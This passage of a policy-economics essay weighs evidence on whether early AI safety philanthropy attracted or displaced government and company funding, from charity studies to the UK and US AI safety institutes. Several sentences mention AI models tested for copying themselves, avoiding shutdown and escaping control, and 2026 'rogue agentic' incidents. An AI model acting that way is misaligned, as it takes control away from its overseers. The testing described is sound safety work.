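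Unlike people in experiments, many ordinary donors don't know exactly what others have contributed. Charities' tax filings, for example, often become public only after donors have given. IZA describes experiments in which people divided money between themselves and a charity. Crowding out was small when the experimenters did not make the source of the charity's other funding apparent, and complete when they said it came from a tax on the participants' own money.

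A newer study in the IZA review suggests that knowing about government funding affects donations outside the laboratory too. It compared US states that used lottery revenue for education with states that did not, between 1989 and 2009, and found that the revenue reduced private donations to education by 8%. Part of the drop came from states that advertised more heavily what the lottery paid for. The main AI safety donors know each other's budgets, so they may react to one another more like the participants in the experiments did, although a person dividing $10 is a poor model of a foundation with a research staff.

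Much of the gap between the field averages and Andreoni and Payne's estimate probably comes from factors that affect both grants and donations. Their simple comparison gave an r of +0.025, close to De Wit and Bekkers' average of +0.06, and r became strongly negative only after they used the instrument to correct for those factors. Payne's 1998 estimate moved from about zero to about −0.5 after the same kind of correction. If many of the estimates in the averages lack such a correction, the averages understate crowding out. Lu found that results differed partly according to whether a study had made one.

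However, correcting for shared causes does not always reveal large effects. According to IZA, the few British and American studies that use instruments tend to find small crowding out, and those that find more attribute it to fundraising. The UK lottery study corrected for shared causes in another way and found crowding in. So preferring corrected estimates is reasonable, but it doesn't justify choosing −0.76 over all the others.

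An average can also be near zero because large opposite effects cancel out. Lu found that results varied with the type of charity and with whether a study accounted for the charity's age. In De Wit and Bekkers' analysis, studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to find crowding out than studies of direct government spending. Central government support was associated with higher donations, while measures that combined several levels of government tended to be associated with lower ones. Lu's average is also a correlation, so it measures how closely grants and donations move together but not how many dollars donors add or withdraw.

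The other newer studies in the IZA review don't narrow the range much. In one, donors cut their gifts more after a tax change when they thought a charity had plenty of other income. In another, covering 19 countries, government spending and private giving rose together, particularly in education, research and the environment. But in a study of 24 countries that allowed for lasting differences between them, people were less likely to volunteer when governments spent more on social programmes. The review concludes that crowding out exists but is far from complete, which is a fair summary of the research as a whole, although the Canadian result is an exception. De Wit and colleagues compared economic, political, signalling and organisational explanations and found that none of them accounted for such scattered results.

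### Do governments respond to private donations?

Most of these studies don't examine how private grants affect government spending, which is the important question for early AI safety funding. Private donors had already begun to pay for the work when governments had to decide whether to spend anything. Evidence that government grants raise or lower private donations doesn't show how those governments responded to private funding.

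Researchers usually treat the government's response to donations as a source of error. For example, IZA describes a study of nineteenth-century Britain in which counties that spent more on poor relief also had charities with higher incomes. Because charity might have influenced poor relief, the researchers used each county's distance from London to isolate the effect of relief on charity. That was sensible for their purposes, but it excluded charity's effect on government spending, which is the effect that matters most for early AI safety funding.

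Heutel studied both directions, using several years of tax returns from a large set of US non-profits. He found that government grants attract donations, particularly to younger charities, which fits the signalling theory. Andreoni and Payne also used tax returns but found a large negative effect. Even whether the estimated effect is positive or negative can therefore depend on which charities economists include and how they correct for factors that influence both grants and donations.

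Heutel's result is encouraging for a government that wants its grants to attract philanthropists to young AI safety groups, but it is less clear that foundation grants are as good at attracting government money. Donors may trust a government grant because they assume that officials checked the charity's accounts and compared it with its rivals. A ministry has its own staff to do this, so it may give little weight to a foundation's opinion unless they don't understand the subject.

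In the published version, Heutel found no evidence that private donations affect government funding, and the negative estimate in his working version was not statistically significant. This only weakly supports an r of zero, because noisy data can hide a real effect. Heutel had raised the question in a 2007 draft on environmental charities, *Crowding Out of Private Donations and Government Grants*. Few other studies have tried to answer it, compared with the 60 in Lu's analysis of the opposite direction.

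Governments may react more strongly than donors to a charity's other income, because an agency can ask applicants about it, whereas an ordinary donor may never find out. But if a group with a large private grant stops applying to agencies, its tax returns will also show more private money and less government money, even though no official has reacted. The evidence from US higher education, where private gifts reduced state support, is consistent with either explanation.

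Tax returns also leave out many of the decisions that matter in AI safety. They record what governments pay to existing charities. If a government reads a grantee's research and sets up its own testing institute, it could spend a great deal because of an early grant, but that money might not appear on the grantee's tax return. The return also wouldn't show a programme that a government decided not to start because philanthropists seemed to be handling the problem already. A study like Heutel's could therefore find an r of zero for every charity in the field even if early grants were greatly changing government spending.

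## Does one source of research money attract or replace another?

Research funding is more like AI safety funding than charity in general is. Both pay for scarce specialists and produce results that others can build on, and both come from companies and government agencies as well as donors. But most of the studies are about how other funders react to government money, so there is again less evidence on how governments react to philanthropists.

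### Federal grants to American universities

*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) uses a National Science Foundation (NSF) survey that divides each university's research spending by field and source. The paper follows 3,460 fields, which roughly correspond to departments, at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014. The federal government paid for 63% of academic research. Companies, non-profits, and state and local governments paid for 5–6% each.

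When a department's federal money rose by 1%, its money from companies rose by about 0.47%, from non-profits by 0.41%, and from state and local governments by 0.22%. Universities' own money made up another 19% of research spending, but Lanahan and colleagues left it out because universities differ in what they count as their own money. Their results therefore can't show whether a university cuts its own research spending when it receives a federal grant.

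Strong departments attract every kind of funder, so shared causes are a problem here, as in the charity studies. To reduce this problem, Lanahan and colleagues compared changes within each department, which removes the effect of lasting advantages such as a famous laboratory. They also controlled for changes in the other funding sources, since a new company partnership might attract both federal agencies and non-profits. They used funding from earlier years as instruments, because this year's surprises can't have affected money that arrived two years ago.

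These steps don't fully solve the problem. If a department becomes steadily more promising over five years, its past and present funding from every source will reflect that. The model also failed the Sargan test, which checks whether the instruments are unrelated to whatever the model leaves unexplained. Lanahan and colleagues reply that the test is unreliable with the 61 instruments they used, and simpler models gave similar results, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

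The results varied a lot by field. The table gives the elasticities that held up in three versions of the model, and a dash means none did.

| Field | Company money | Non-profit money | State and local money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 0.54 | 0.65 | – |
| Engineering | 0.58 | – | 0.42 |
| Physical sciences | 0.45 | – | – |
| Social sciences and psychology | – | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics and computer science | – | – | – |
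| Environmental science | – | – | – |

Mathematics and computer science, the closest of these fields to AI safety, showed no reliable effect overall. But among the departments that spent the most on research, it had the largest elasticities in the study, 1.21 for companies and 1.06 for non-profits. Outside funders may follow federal money only to the leading computer science departments. The high estimates could also be partly luck, since Lanahan and colleagues estimated effects for many small groups and some will be too high by chance.

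The response rate, r, equals the elasticity times the amount of outside money for each dollar of federal money. The average life science department at a public university received about $22 million from the federal government, $2.4 million from non-profits and $1.7 million from companies. Lanahan and colleagues estimate that another $224,000 of federal money went with $12,800 more from non-profits and $8,900 more from companies, which is about 10 cents for each federal dollar, or an r of +0.1. In the engineering departments that spent the most on research, $150,000 of federal money went with $9,500 from state and local governments, an r of about +0.06. Elasticities of around a half therefore amount to very little money when the other funders give little to begin with.

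Older studies that Lanahan and colleagues cite found larger responses. Diamond estimated that a dollar of federal spending on basic research brought in 62 cents from industry, and Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood estimated that a dollar for academic life sciences brought in 26 cents from all non-federal sources. All three estimates are positive, but Lanahan and colleagues say the results are sensitive to the period and the sample.

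Many departments received no money from some types of outside funder. Companies, for example, gave nothing in a third of the observations. Because zero has no logarithm, Lanahan and colleagues replaced each zero with a one, so a department's first company contract looks like an enormous percentage increase. The elasticities therefore combine new funders arriving with existing funders giving more. For a young field like AI safety, a separate estimate for new funders would be more useful.

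### More gifts, but smaller ones

A new funder may not increase total funding. Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023), in *Research Grants Crowding Out and Crowding In Donations to Higher Education*, examined every private donation to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. NSF research grants increased the number of donations but reduced their average size. If 100 gifts of $100 became 110 gifts of $90, for example, the university would receive $100 less in total.

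Neither effect appeared for other federal research money. If donors cared only about the university's total budget, they should have reacted to every agency's money the same way. A better explanation may be that an NSF grant impresses people who wouldn't otherwise have given, while some donors decide that the university now needs less from them. Previous donors did react differently from new ones, as did people living in the state from those outside it.

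This result comes from one university, whose alumni have ties to it that few AI safety donors have to a grantee. But it suggests that the number of new funders a field attracts is a poor measure of crowding in. An early grant could persuade five small donors to support a research group and also lead one large donor to halve its contribution.

### Public money and company research

Companies may account for the largest share of outside effort in AI safety, so how they respond to public research money is especially relevant. David, Hall and Toole reviewed the evidence in 2000, in *Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?* In 2019, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen still described the results as mixed, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* Lanahan and colleagues attribute the lack of agreement about companies to selection bias, because firms that win public money differ from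 those that don't.

In their own study, published in a journal in 2025, Moretti and colleagues cover 26 industries in 26 wealthy countries from 1987 to 2009. They compare the research that governments paid companies to do with the research that companies paid for themselves a year later. This comparison alone could mislead, because governments may support industries that are already thriving or rescue ones that are struggling. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in public funding that came from defence budgets and had nothing to do with an industry's prospects.

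Wars, terrorist attacks and elections change how much a country spends on defence research. Some industries, such as aerospace, always receive a large share of that money, while others, such as textiles, receive little. Moretti and colleagues multiplied each country's total defence research budget by the share an industry would usually get, based on American and French patterns. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, this method predicts a large increase for American aerospace, a small one for American textiles, and none for German aerospace, because Germany kept shrinking its military.

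A 10% increase in public money is estimated to raise companies' own research spending by about 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 9%). In US aerospace, about $3.0 billion of defence research money in 2002 brought in about $1.9 billion of private money, an r of +0.64. French data gave a smaller industry-level estimate of about 3.5%, but the difference could be due to chance.

One objection is that war could lead companies to do more research even without public research money, because they expect more orders. Moretti and colleagues checked this against defence spending on equipment and wages. If expected orders explained the result, that spending should also have predicted company research, but it didn't. They still don't rule the explanation out entirely.

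Their correction made a positive relationship stronger, whereas Andreoni and Payne's turned a positive relationship negative. Moretti and colleagues suggest that governments may favour struggling industries, which would hide some of the crowding in, or that errors in the data weakened the relationship in the simple comparison.

Both kinds of bias probably exist in AI safety. Alarming events make crowding in look larger than it is. But early funders also look for neglected work, so their money tends to go where outside money is scarce, which makes crowding in look smaller than it is. Nobody can say in advance which bias is larger, so a better study could find either more crowding in or less.

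A more serious limitation for AI safety is that the defence result concerns public money paid to companies, whereas early funders mostly paid non-profits and universities. When Moretti and colleagues added public research money for universities and government laboratories to their model, they found it had no significant effect on company research. This is weak evidence, because they included that money only as a check on their main result, but it doesn't suggest that companies respond much to research done elsewhere.

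### Health research and private patents

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence on research done outside companies. It covers how grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) affected patents by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012. NIH reviewers score applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cutoff should be about as good as those just below it.

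Azoulay and colleagues separated the effect of the money from the promise of the research by using funding windfalls that were mostly luck. Suppose 20 applications on one approach to cancer fall close to the funding cutoff. On average, about 10 should get funding, so if 13 do, that area of research gets a windfall of three grants. This method is more convincing than relying on a department's past funding.

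"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" found that an extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The paper counted all private patents in related areas, including those that didn't cite NIH research, so the 2.7 is a net gain after subtracting any patents lost because public research led companies to abandon other work.

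We can't calculate a response rate from this result, because the study measured patents, not spending. Companies might have spent more on research, or they might have got more patents from the same budget because publicly funded scientists had shown them where to look. In the second case, r is zero even though the grants did a great deal of good. Similarly, an AI safety funder that publishes a useful testing method could improve a company's safety work without changing the company's safety budget.

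Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. Earlier studies missed these patents because they compared spending on a disease with results for the same disease. Long and unpredictable delays between grants and patents cause a similar problem. Azoulay and colleagues avoided it by tracing citations from patents to papers and from papers to grants. The effects of an AI safety grant could be just as hard to find by looking only at safety budgets.

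### When philanthropists pay first

In the United States, philanthropy pays for enough research that governments could reasonably take it into account. Murray (2013), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, estimated that it provides almost 30% of research money at the 50 universities that spend the most on research. But she counted everything that universities spend from their own funds as philanthropy. Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023), in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*, count about a quarter of that spending as philanthropy, because universities' own funds also include money from tuition and licences. Under their assumption, Murray's figures put philanthropy's share at about 14%.

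Conn and colleagues estimate that science philanthropy totaled $21.5 billion in 2021, about 42% of what the federal government gave to the same universities and non-profits. The total includes income from old endowments, and they admit to some "educated financial guesswork".

Donors choose their causes partly based on what governments fund, so the amounts each gives can't alone show whether philanthropy attracts government money. Murray distinguishes donors who fill gaps from those who add to fields that are already well funded. The Gates Foundation filled a gap when it began paying for malaria research, which had received little money from governments or others. David Koch's $100 million gift for cancer research at MIT in 2007 went to a field with very large public and private budgets, and it followed a shift in the NIH's priorities. A chart of the Koch gift and later federal grants to his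 institute might suggest that the gift attracted the grants, although the government's interest came first.

Big donors favour practical research, particularly in medicine. Murray found that 73% of the money from individual gifts over $10 million went to such fields, compared with 56% of federal money. She argues that officials should take philanthropy into account when they decide what to fund. If they moved money out of medicine because donors were funding it, philanthropy would be crowding out public money for medicine, even if the move made sense for science as a whole. Murray doesn't measure how often officials do this.

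Supporters of science philanthropy often describe donors starting work that governments later expand. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, a 2025 essay by Conn and the same co-authors in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives two examples. The Sloan Foundation's initial $8 million grant helped start the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, an astronomy project that governments and philanthropists have supported for more than 25 years. In 2011, three philanthropic organisations held a meeting on nanoscience and neuroscience that led to the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme with public and private funding.

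These cases show that the pattern is possible, but not how common it is. People tell the story of the $8 million grant because the survey succeeded. Neuroscience also had large public budgets before the 2011 meeting, so the government might have spent similar amounts on brain research anyway, perhaps on different projects.

Philanthropy can attract public money that does not last, as happened with a telescope in California. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and other donors gave over $60 million to build an array of radio dishes to search for signals from other civilisations. Public money helped to run the observatory, but California cut its support when the state ran short of money in 2008. Federal funders cut theirs too, because the array had performed worse than they expected. Allen then gave more to make up for the loss.

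Conn and colleagues say that philanthropy was the main source of support for American basic research until 1940. Federal spending then grew rapidly after the Second World War, and some foundations, including Rockefeller, deliberately withdrew from their leading role in science. This fits the theory that donors who care about total funding withdraw when a government starts to pay. The war and postwar science policy explain the growth in federal spending better than earlier donations do. But much of the federal money went to universities and institutes that philanthropists had helped to build since the late nineteenth century, so the early gifts probably affected where the money went and what it could achieve. In the first five or ten years after they were made, those gifts would have appeared to attract no public money.

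The pattern may also be getting less reliable. The Universities Research Association's *The Role of Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026), a report on a forum held that May, describes the model in which "philanthropy seeds, government scales" as increasingly strained. Speakers from Arizona State University described a case where the model worked, in which donors paid to show that a compact X-ray laser was feasible and significant federal money followed. But they doubted that large projects could still rely on federal support. More researchers are applying to foundations as competition for federal grants grows. The speakers came from foundations, universities and related bodies, so the report is evidence of what people in research funding worry about, but it doesn't measure how often governments take over.

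### Which results apply to AI safety

The university elasticities don't transfer directly to AI safety, where outside money makes up much more of the total. The rough estimates for 2025 put outside money at 1 to 1.8 times what philanthropists gave, so an elasticity of 0.4 would give an r of +0.4 to +0.7. Ten years ago, when there was hardly any outside money, the same elasticity would have given an r close to zero. The calculation leaves out the most important event in a young field, which is a ministry or company spending its first dollar.

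Lanahan and colleagues also included only departments that received federal money in all five years. These made up 35% of the fields in the survey and received 91% of the federal money. Agencies that fund such departments already have programmes, staff and budgets that they can adjust a little each year. Catastrophic AI risk had few such programmes when early funders began, so agencies had to decide whether to start one. That decision may depend on a few officials and on current politics, and an average across thousands of established departments cannot predict it.

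Some of the reasons for crowding in should still apply. Moretti and colleagues suggest that once one project has paid fixed costs, such as laboratories and training, other projects can benefit. They also found that public money for an industry in one country raised company research in the same industry abroad, which suggests that knowledge or skilled people crossed borders. Published AI safety research can cross borders just as easily. They also suggest that public money helps firms that can't borrow enough, but this hardly applies to frontier developers, which already get billions from investors.

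The profit motive is a bigger difference. Companies spend more of their own money on aerospace or drugs after public research because that research helps them make products they can sell. Some AI safety work also helps companies make products, including methods that make a chatbot follow instructions. But companies have much less reason to add their own money to work on a test that might delay a model's release. They could also respond to safety research by spending more on making models capable, which would count as crowding in for the industry but add nothing to safety.

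Spending is also a worse measure of research effort in AI safety than in a large field, because researchers are scarce. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that public money can raise specialists' pay as well as the amount of research they do. An early funder could therefore cause a company to spend more on its safety team just by bidding up the pay of the same people.

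## Did early spending bring governments in?

The history of governments that have started spending on a problem is better evidence of why they do so than studies of established charities and university departments, from which we can learn little about it. The United Kingdom is the most useful case. It was the first country to get leading AI companies to agree to government tests of their models before release, and by then philanthropists had been paying for work on catastrophic AI risk for most of a decade.

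### How Britain came to pay for AI safety

In late March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply general principles to AI and barely mentioned existential risk.

On 24 April, ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that power chatbots. They modelled it on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines and wanted it to help the country build and adopt such models safely. They had first promised such a taskforce in mid-March, in a review of defence and foreign policy.

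A month after the April announcement, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by bringing up the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing those risks to pandemics and nuclear war, and each agreed to let the taskforce test models before release. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had just called in the *Financial Times* for a slower race towards "God-like AI". By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and worked mainly on safety, and in November Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

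Sunak lost the 2024 election, but the Labour government kept the institute. In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security* describes a new focus on cyber-attacks, crime and weapons, with help from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

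Its budget then stopped growing. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a £240 million settlement in June 2025. DSIT (2025), the science department that ran the institute, put this at £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. The department said in a footnote that the money would "maintain current operations", but inflation would make £60 million buy less each year. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved the institute to the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

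The larger increase came that October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that the Chancellor, John Healey, was giving the institute an additional £120 million. Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, this would raise its budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. The money was part of a wider package. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary from the technology industry's trade body, lists more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for biosecurity.

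### What philanthropists had already paid for

When Hogarth took over, the science department had one full-time researcher working on frontier AI, according to the taskforce's first progress report. The taskforce therefore relied heavily on outsiders at first. Its early partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent non-profit METR. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals' parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the taskforce's advisory board.

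ARC Evals also had a method that the government could use. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could get money and computers, copy itself and avoid being shut down. TIME therefore slightly overstates its case when it claims that such testing was possible only inside AI companies before the British institute existed. The institute later ran its own tests of whether models could escape their creators' control and act for long periods without supervision. Its staff then released a free testing tool, Inspect, which METR adopted, so the government's spending also helped a philanthropic grantee.

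Jade Leung is the clearest example of someone who moved from early-funded work into government. She helped lead the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research group that Open Philanthropy supported, then worked at OpenAI before joining the government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and building its research. She also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. But OpenAI also paid for some of her experience, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

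Philanthropy also helped to put extinction on Sunak's agenda. The Center for AI Safety produced the declaration he asked the company heads about. The Center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so if TIME is right, Sunak had heard about it in advance. But he may well have paid attention because of who signed it, and a letter signed only by the Center's own staff would probably not have reached him.

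### What the rival explanations predict

At least four other causes could have produced the same spending. ChatGPT made AI a subject on which every minister needed a view. Company heads had direct access to the Prime Minister. British governments wanted the country to lead in a new technology, and in 2026 AI models were involved in real security incidents. The explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about when the money would arrive, whom the government would hire and what work it would give those people.

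| Explanation | Timing | Staffing | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early philanthropy | Money follows grants, and more of it where grants were larger | People from grantee organisations | Loss of control, engineered pathogens |
| ChatGPT | Money soon after November 2022, in many countries at once | Whoever is available | Whatever worries the public, including jobs and misinformation |
| Company heads | Money or agreements after meetings | People from companies | Voluntary testing on terms that companies accept |
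| National ambition | Money alongside industrial plans and summits | Domestic talent | Home-grown models, growth, prestige |
| 2026 incidents | New money from summer 2026 | Security specialists | Hacking, agents that escape control |

ChatGPT and national ambition are the explanations that best fit the timing of the first £100 million. Early funders had been making grants since the mid-2010s without attracting anything on this scale, but ministers committed the money within five months of ChatGPT's release. Britain's *National AI Strategy* had already stated in 2021 that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously, but it took ChatGPT's popularity to get that concern a budget.

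Ministers announced the £100 million a month before the Downing Street meeting, so the meeting cannot have prompted it, but it explains why the taskforce had models to test. Companies also strongly influenced the terms. TIME reports that officials asked for the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and its developer's most valuable secret). The companies refused, and officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

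Philanthropy is a much better explanation for the agenda. A government that wanted to catch up with ChatGPT would have set up something like the taskforce of April 2023, which emphasised building and adopting models. It would have had less reason to be testing models for bioweapons and loss-of-control risks by the autumn. Between those dates, the Center for AI Safety published its declaration, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another early grantee, was still attracting attention by calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But no grant had paid for some of the other warnings in those months, such as those of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The March white paper is weak evidence of how far opinion moved, because officials take months to draft such documents and most of the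 text probably predated GPT-4.

The staffing of Britain's institute is weak evidence that early spending led the government to create it. By 2023, most people who had studied catastrophic AI risk full-time had worked for a grantee, a frontier developer or both, so a government that decided to act for its own reasons would have had to hire the same people. Their presence is good evidence, though, that early spending helped the institute start quickly, as the capacity argument predicts.

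Company influence and philanthropy also overlap. Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. When Dario Amodei told a Prime Minister that AI was dangerous, early funders could claim some of the credit, but only a little, because both companies have since raised far more from ordinary investors.

Security incidents are the best explanation for the £120 million in 2026. AI safety philanthropy grew quickly in 2025 while the institute's planned budget stayed flat, but British departments fix their budgets several years ahead, so the flat plan doesn't prove that officials were ignoring the growth. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the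 world took websites offline after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and such a unit would have been unlikely in the 2024 Budget.

National ambition was still a motive. HM Treasury wants Britain to remain "at the forefront" of understanding AI risks, and the same package pays for chip design and British AI companies. techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission, partly because it sees the institute as a source of influence abroad. Early spending mattered here mostly because it had helped build the institute, which already had staff, tools and access to models. A chancellor who wanted to react to the incidents could expand it, which is much faster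 than founding a new one.

### How much could early funders claim?

The institute's budget for 2025/26 and the four following years comes to £306 million, or £426 million with the new money. No early funder can claim credit for the whole sum. If early spending raised the chance that Britain would have such an institute by 10 percentage points, it brought in about £43 million in expectation. If Britain would otherwise have founded the same institute a year later, early spending brought in one extra year of funding, about £60 million.

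Another possibility, which fits the events of 2023 better, is that early spending changed how the government used its money without increasing the total. Suppose the government would have spent £100 million on a taskforce in any case, but without early funders would have used £80 million of it to help British firms adopt AI. Early spending would then have moved £80 million towards safety. This is still crowding in, but it would not show up in a count of new government programmes.

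Calculating r from any of these sums means dividing it by the early spending that produced it, and the choice of which spending to count could easily change the answer tenfold. The narrowest option is to count only the money that went to a handful of groups, including the Center for AI Safety, ARC Evals and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The broadest is to count everything philanthropists had spent on the field by 2023, including grants that had no effect on any minister.

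Several funders can also take credit for the same money. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending attracts £2 of private research spending on average. If a foundation takes credit for a public programme and the private money that followed it, and the government also takes credit for the private money, their combined claims will count the private money twice.

### The United States had more grants and a smaller institute

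Early funders put more into American policy work than into British. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Ben Buchanan, who worked there, became a White House adviser on AI under President Biden.

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside the government. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that it was funding fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. A fellow costs the host office nothing, and few congressional offices can afford a specialist in AI, so the fellows probably added expertise and did not just replace staff the offices would have hired. It is harder to know whether they changed any decisions. Offices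 that ask for an AI fellow are already interested in AI, so they would probably propose more AI bills than other offices even if the fellow had no influence.

The US institute opened at about the same time as the British one, after Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The Commerce Department hired Christiano to lead the institute's safety work. Donald Trump's administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said its standards would not hold innovators back, but the centre kept testing models.

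CAISI has never had much money. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, split over two years, raises the 2026 figure to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British budget of £66 million for 2025/26 is about six to eight times CAISI's, at TIME's exchange rate. TIME's own estimate was about ten times, but it compared Britain's initial £100 million with a single year of American money.

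The United States has the think tanks and the fellows but a smaller institute than Britain, which is evidence against the idea that philanthropy determined how much governments spent. Political systems probably explain more of the difference. A British prime minister with a parliamentary majority can find £100 million within weeks, while an American agency needs Congress to vote for its budget every year. CAISI's budget also understates what the US government does. Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The letter was mainly about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models, so the centre has less freedom as well as less money.

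Organisations with philanthropic backing are trying to increase CAISI's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that Coefficient Giving has supported, calculates that even a minimal CAISI would need $26 million a year for the staff and computing power its assigned tasks require. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised a letter asking for more money for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which AI companies and universities also signed. The 2026 spending bill allowed NIST up to $55 million for AI research and measurement, but CAISI's share did not grow.

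That could soon change. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to make the centre permanent, change its name again and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote for the money separately. If it did, the extra $10 million a year would be a large return on a few advocates' salaries, unless the year's incidents would have persuaded Congress anyway.

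### Institutes in other countries

Ten governments and blocs formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Japan opened its institute that February, Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre in May, and Canada and South Korea followed in November. France and India announced theirs early in 2025, and Australia later that year.

Early funders had spent very little in most of these countries. The institutes there are better explained by ChatGPT, which reached everyone at once, and by governments copying each other after the British summit. Early spending may have had an indirect effect, if it helped give the British institute its focus on safety and other governments then followed the British example. But both steps are uncertain, so early spending should get only a little credit for these institutes.

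Hogarth told TIME that AI safety work is "a global public good". In the basic economic model of public goods, every other country has a reason to let Britain pay for it. The number of institutes suggests that other countries did contribute, but their budgets are weaker evidence of this. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than even CAISI gets, and France created its institute without setting up a new body. A government can join the network, attend the summits and get most of the prestige at low cost, while relying on British tests for much of the information.

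### The opposition that the spending attracted

Early funders' policy work also led others to spend money and effort opposing it, which the response rate (r) leaves out. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on advocacy, a government responds by spending $5 million more on testing models, and companies spend $20 million to defeat the laws the advocates wanted. Then r is +0.5, because the companies' money neither funded work on the problem nor was diverted from it, but the foundation may still have lost more than it gained.

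In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections, about ten times the yearly appropriation of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The first candidate the group chose to oppose was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI safety.

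Companies would have lobbied against costly rules whoever proposed them, so early funders did not cause all of this spending. Companies also don't oppose everything early funders want. In Britain and the United States, industry groups have asked for bigger budgets for testing institutes, which offer companies free expertise and cannot force them to do anything. Most industry money has gone toward opposing binding laws. Philanthropy is therefore more likely to attract government money for voluntary testing than for mandatory inspections.

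Some of the opposition targeted the funders. In early 2024 *VentureBeat*, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because of his links to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the early money. David Sacks's claim about manufactured distrust carried more weight because he was a White House adviser. In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would hurt its smaller rivals.

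When *Politico* described the fellowships as a billionaire's network in Washington, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. His reply answers the charge that the funder picked individual staff, but a funder can still influence policy by choosing which fellowship to pay for. *Politico* later found that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society, so the early funders were not the only ones with this kind of access.

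Coefficient Giving also argues that it supports technological progress as well as safety, and in 2025 it launched a $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and scientific research. That counts against the idea that its donors are hostile to technology in general. The main US testing centre's budget stayed flat at $10 million despite years of grants and fellowships, which also counts against Sacks's account of the donors' power.

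The campaign money has since prompted spending by the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Early funders' advocacy may have helped start this contest, but companies now supply much of the money on both sides.

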